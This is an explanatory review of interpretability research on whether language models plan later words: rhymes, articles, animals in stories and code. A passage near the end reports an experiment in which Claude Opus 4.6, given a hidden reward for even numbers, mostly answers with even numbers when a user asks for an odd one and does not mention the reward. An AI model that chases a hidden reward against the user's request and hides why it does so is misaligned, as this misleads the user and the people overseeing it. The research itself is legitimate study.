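Observations by Maar and colleagues are consistent with this. In Gemma2 9B, where they could change the rhyme at the line break, they found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active on such a word at the end of the first line and on the line break that followed, but not on the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active on the words but not on the line breaks.

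Even in Gemma-3-27B, the line break can control the rhyme but isn't the model's only source for it. Maar and colleagues prevented the model from attending to the last word, to the line break or to both, and it rhymed badly only when both were blocked.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues use two conditions similar to those of Hanna and Ameisen. The model plans forward if it represents a later word or its sound in advance, and backward if that representation affects the words leading up to the later word. They tested for both kinds of planning in 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

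Their method is steering, which adds a vector to a state instead of replacing it. For two groups of rhymes, such as words like "brick" and words like "pain", the vector is

s = 1.5 × (average state for "pain" lines − average state for "brick" lines)

Each average covers 85 first lines, and the researchers added s at one token and one layer. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2, so the two studies agree on every model family that both tested.

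If changing the sound stored at "brick" makes the last word rhyme with the new sound, that is weak evidence of planning. The change is much like editing the prompt so that the line ends in a different word, and a model that used the stored sound only when choosing the last word would also rhyme with the new one. The case for planning in all 23 models therefore depends on the words between "brick" and the last word.

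To test whether the middle words of a line lead up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues had models complete second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without the first line or the last word. If the middle words do lead up to the rhyme, a model should often produce a word like "trick" even with no first line to rhyme with. Every model did so more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the middle words favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as they had favoured the old one. For example, steering changed one line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

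Some of this effect may come from meaning rather than rhyme. "Night", "light" and "bright" rhyme but also have related meanings, so a vector built from lines that end in them could make the model write about light. The word "golden" would then make "light" likely whether or not the model was preparing a rhyme. Steering towards the same imagery without the rhyme would help separate the effect of meaning from that of rhyme.

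In Gemma2 9B, the researchers also examined points partway through the second line where steering changed the model's preferred wording, such as from "every trick" to "sun and rain". They ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those from the steered run. Across four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the two wordings. The rhyme information therefore affected the choice of a word that comes before the rhyme word, at least in these hand-picked examples.

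### A less favourable result for Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen got a different answer for Qwen-3. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. That is fairly high, since the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

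They then tested whether the new middle words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original lines and the steered lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both cases. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often with either set of middle words. They conclude that the models plan forward but show little backward planning in couplets.

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. The two studies seem to contradict each other, but they tested the middle words differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the middle words were the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model could get the rhyme directly, largely without the middle words. Their test could therefore miss weak preparation, whereas Maar and colleagues counted any result above chance. Running both tests on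 the same Qwen3 couplets would show whether the findings conflict.

Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over shorter distances. In the larger models, a few couplet circuits contained a feature for a particular word, such as "night", and this feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. Larger models did this more often, but few outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

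### Facts or definitions?

Nainani and colleagues tested the carrot line on Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both of their criteria for planning. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last step. They conclude that the model improvised this rhyme.

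| Study | Evidence required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the state at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B, of 14 models |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the middle words favour it above chance | All 23 models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The same features cause the rhyme and make the model prepare for it | Forward planning in larger Qwen-3 models, little backward planning |
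| Nainani and colleagues | A feature for the later word changes the next word and others before it | None in Gemma-2-2B, on one couplet |

Much of the disagreement is over definitions. "Implicit planning in 23 models" and "one model with an active planning site" can both be true, because steering at the last word counts as evidence for the first claim, while the second concerns only the line break. Where the two studies made the same measurement, they got similar results. All the studies also allow for models that rhyme by looking back at the first line.

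The studies also differ in what they count as a plan. Nainani and colleagues look for a particular word, while Maar and colleagues mostly look for a sound that many words share. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models towards "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. A model could therefore prepare for a sound without having chosen the word, and so pass Maar and colleagues' test but not the other.

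It is still unclear how much the middle words of a line prepare for the rhyme. The above-chance results in every model could reflect anything from a slight bias in wording to a line built around its last word. The rabbit example shows a line built around its last word, but no study has shown that this is common in open models.

### Articles, animals and code

Shorter dependencies give more consistent results. Maar and colleagues used a vector to steer models toward "heart", for example, at the end of questions whose answer was "an eye". All 23 models then wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. Consistent with this, Hanna and Ameisen found that boosting the features for a planned noun helps models choose "an".

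The features for a noun such as "accountant" seem to affect the choice between "a" and "an" largely by activating other features, which then determine the article. They could instead raise the probability of "an" directly, just because "an" and "accountant" often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun's features while holding all other features fixed. The boost then had a much weaker effect and hurt performance as often as it helped.

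Some models failed to use an answer they could work out. When asked to complete a sentence about how many dogs remained, smaller Qwen-3 models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog". The number was correct, but they had not used it to choose the verb. A reader that extracted "1" from the state before the verb would therefore have predicted the later text correctly from information the model had not used to prepare for it.

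Maar and colleagues tested the same kind of sentence on Gemma3 27B. In an example where three keys remained, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone had not caused the change in number. Steering worked unusually well in this example; across the test questions with the answer 3, it produced "is" only 9.4% of the time.

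Hanna and Ameisen also tested one of the properties that Dong and colleagues had predicted with probes, the animal that a model would introduce into a story. They repeated the probing on Llama-3-8B and got similar scores. Then they took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the state at the end of the first with the state from the second, at every layer. In all the models they tested, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change.

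The probe could therefore predict the animal from a state that had little effect on it. This may be because the model chooses the animal later, using the story's opening sentence. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the text before the animal, such as "a small, curious", would usually fit almost any animal. Alternatively, the model may have stored its choice at several tokens, and the researchers replaced only one copy.

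Nainani and colleagues found that a model can plan towards a wrong answer when writing code. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. The base version solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the instruction-tuned version had planned. In one failure, the base version had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features produced the correct formula. This shows that those features affected the outcome, but the model could have written the minus sign without intending to.

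### Editing a description

Natural language autoencoders offer another way to intervene. Researchers edit the verbaliser's description of a state, and the reconstructor turns both versions into vectors. If Δ is the edited vector minus the original one, the intervention on a state h is

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break of the carrot couplet. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. At sufficient strength the model stopped writing "rabbit", and one completion became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

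The intervention worked about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the added vector overrode the rhyme instead of moving the model to another word that fit. It is therefore unclear whether the reconstructor changed a plan or produced a vector that makes "mouse" likely in almost any text.

The second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a small function that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always replied with an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at the last character of the reward tag. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with no added vector or with a random vector of the same kind.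 All its replies were still numbers.

The edit changed the model's information about the reward and did not specify an odd number. A vector that only promotes the word "penalty" would not obviously make the model answer 37 instead of 42. To reach 37, the model had to combine the changed information with the rule about even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore argue that the description captured a belief about the situation that came before the choice of a number. This is better evidence about the model's internal reasoning than the rhyme example, because the edited content differs from the output that changed.

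Even so, the vector may have erased the reward instead of turning it into a penalty. Without the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so anything that removed the reward's influence could produce the same result. The control doesn't rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to remove that particular information. A better test would ask for any number. A penalty for even numbers should then make the model prefer odd ones, whereas erasing the reward should give it no such reason.

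The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup on the public version of the model. The experiment is best understood as showing that this kind of belief can be edited. It doesn't show how often the descriptions are right. The intervention also tests only the part of a description that the researchers edited, because a false claim that appears in both versions mostly cancels out when one vector is subtracted from the other.

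### What patching can get wrong

An intervention can fail even if the model uses the information. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing any one of the five heads had no effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in about half the completions. If a model keeps several copies of a plan, changing one may not change the output because the others still determine it. Patching at the wrong layer can fail for a similar reason. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the state at the line break in Opus 4.6 with one rebuilt from the edited description, nothing changed. The same method consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer at which earlier work had located the plan.

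An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Replacing a whole state changes everything it contains, not just the information of interest. Ma and Rui reduced this problem by using words with similar meanings. They also checked, at the last word but not at the line break, that states from an unrelated sentence or made up entirely of zeros did not produce the new rhyme. In steering, multiplying a feature by five or seven can create a state that the model would never compute by itself. If the output then turns into nonsense, the loss of a later word is little evidence of planning.

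A successful intervention may show only that changing a state can change the output. Ma and Rui raise this concern about their own result, since the model might respond to a rhyme inserted at the line break without normally relying on the one already there. Another test is to remove the information and see whether the model can still do the task. Maar and colleagues came close to this by blocking attention in Gemma-3-27B, and the model still rhymed by using the first line's last word. The model therefore doesn't need the state at the line break in order to rhyme, even though changing that state can redirect the rhyme.
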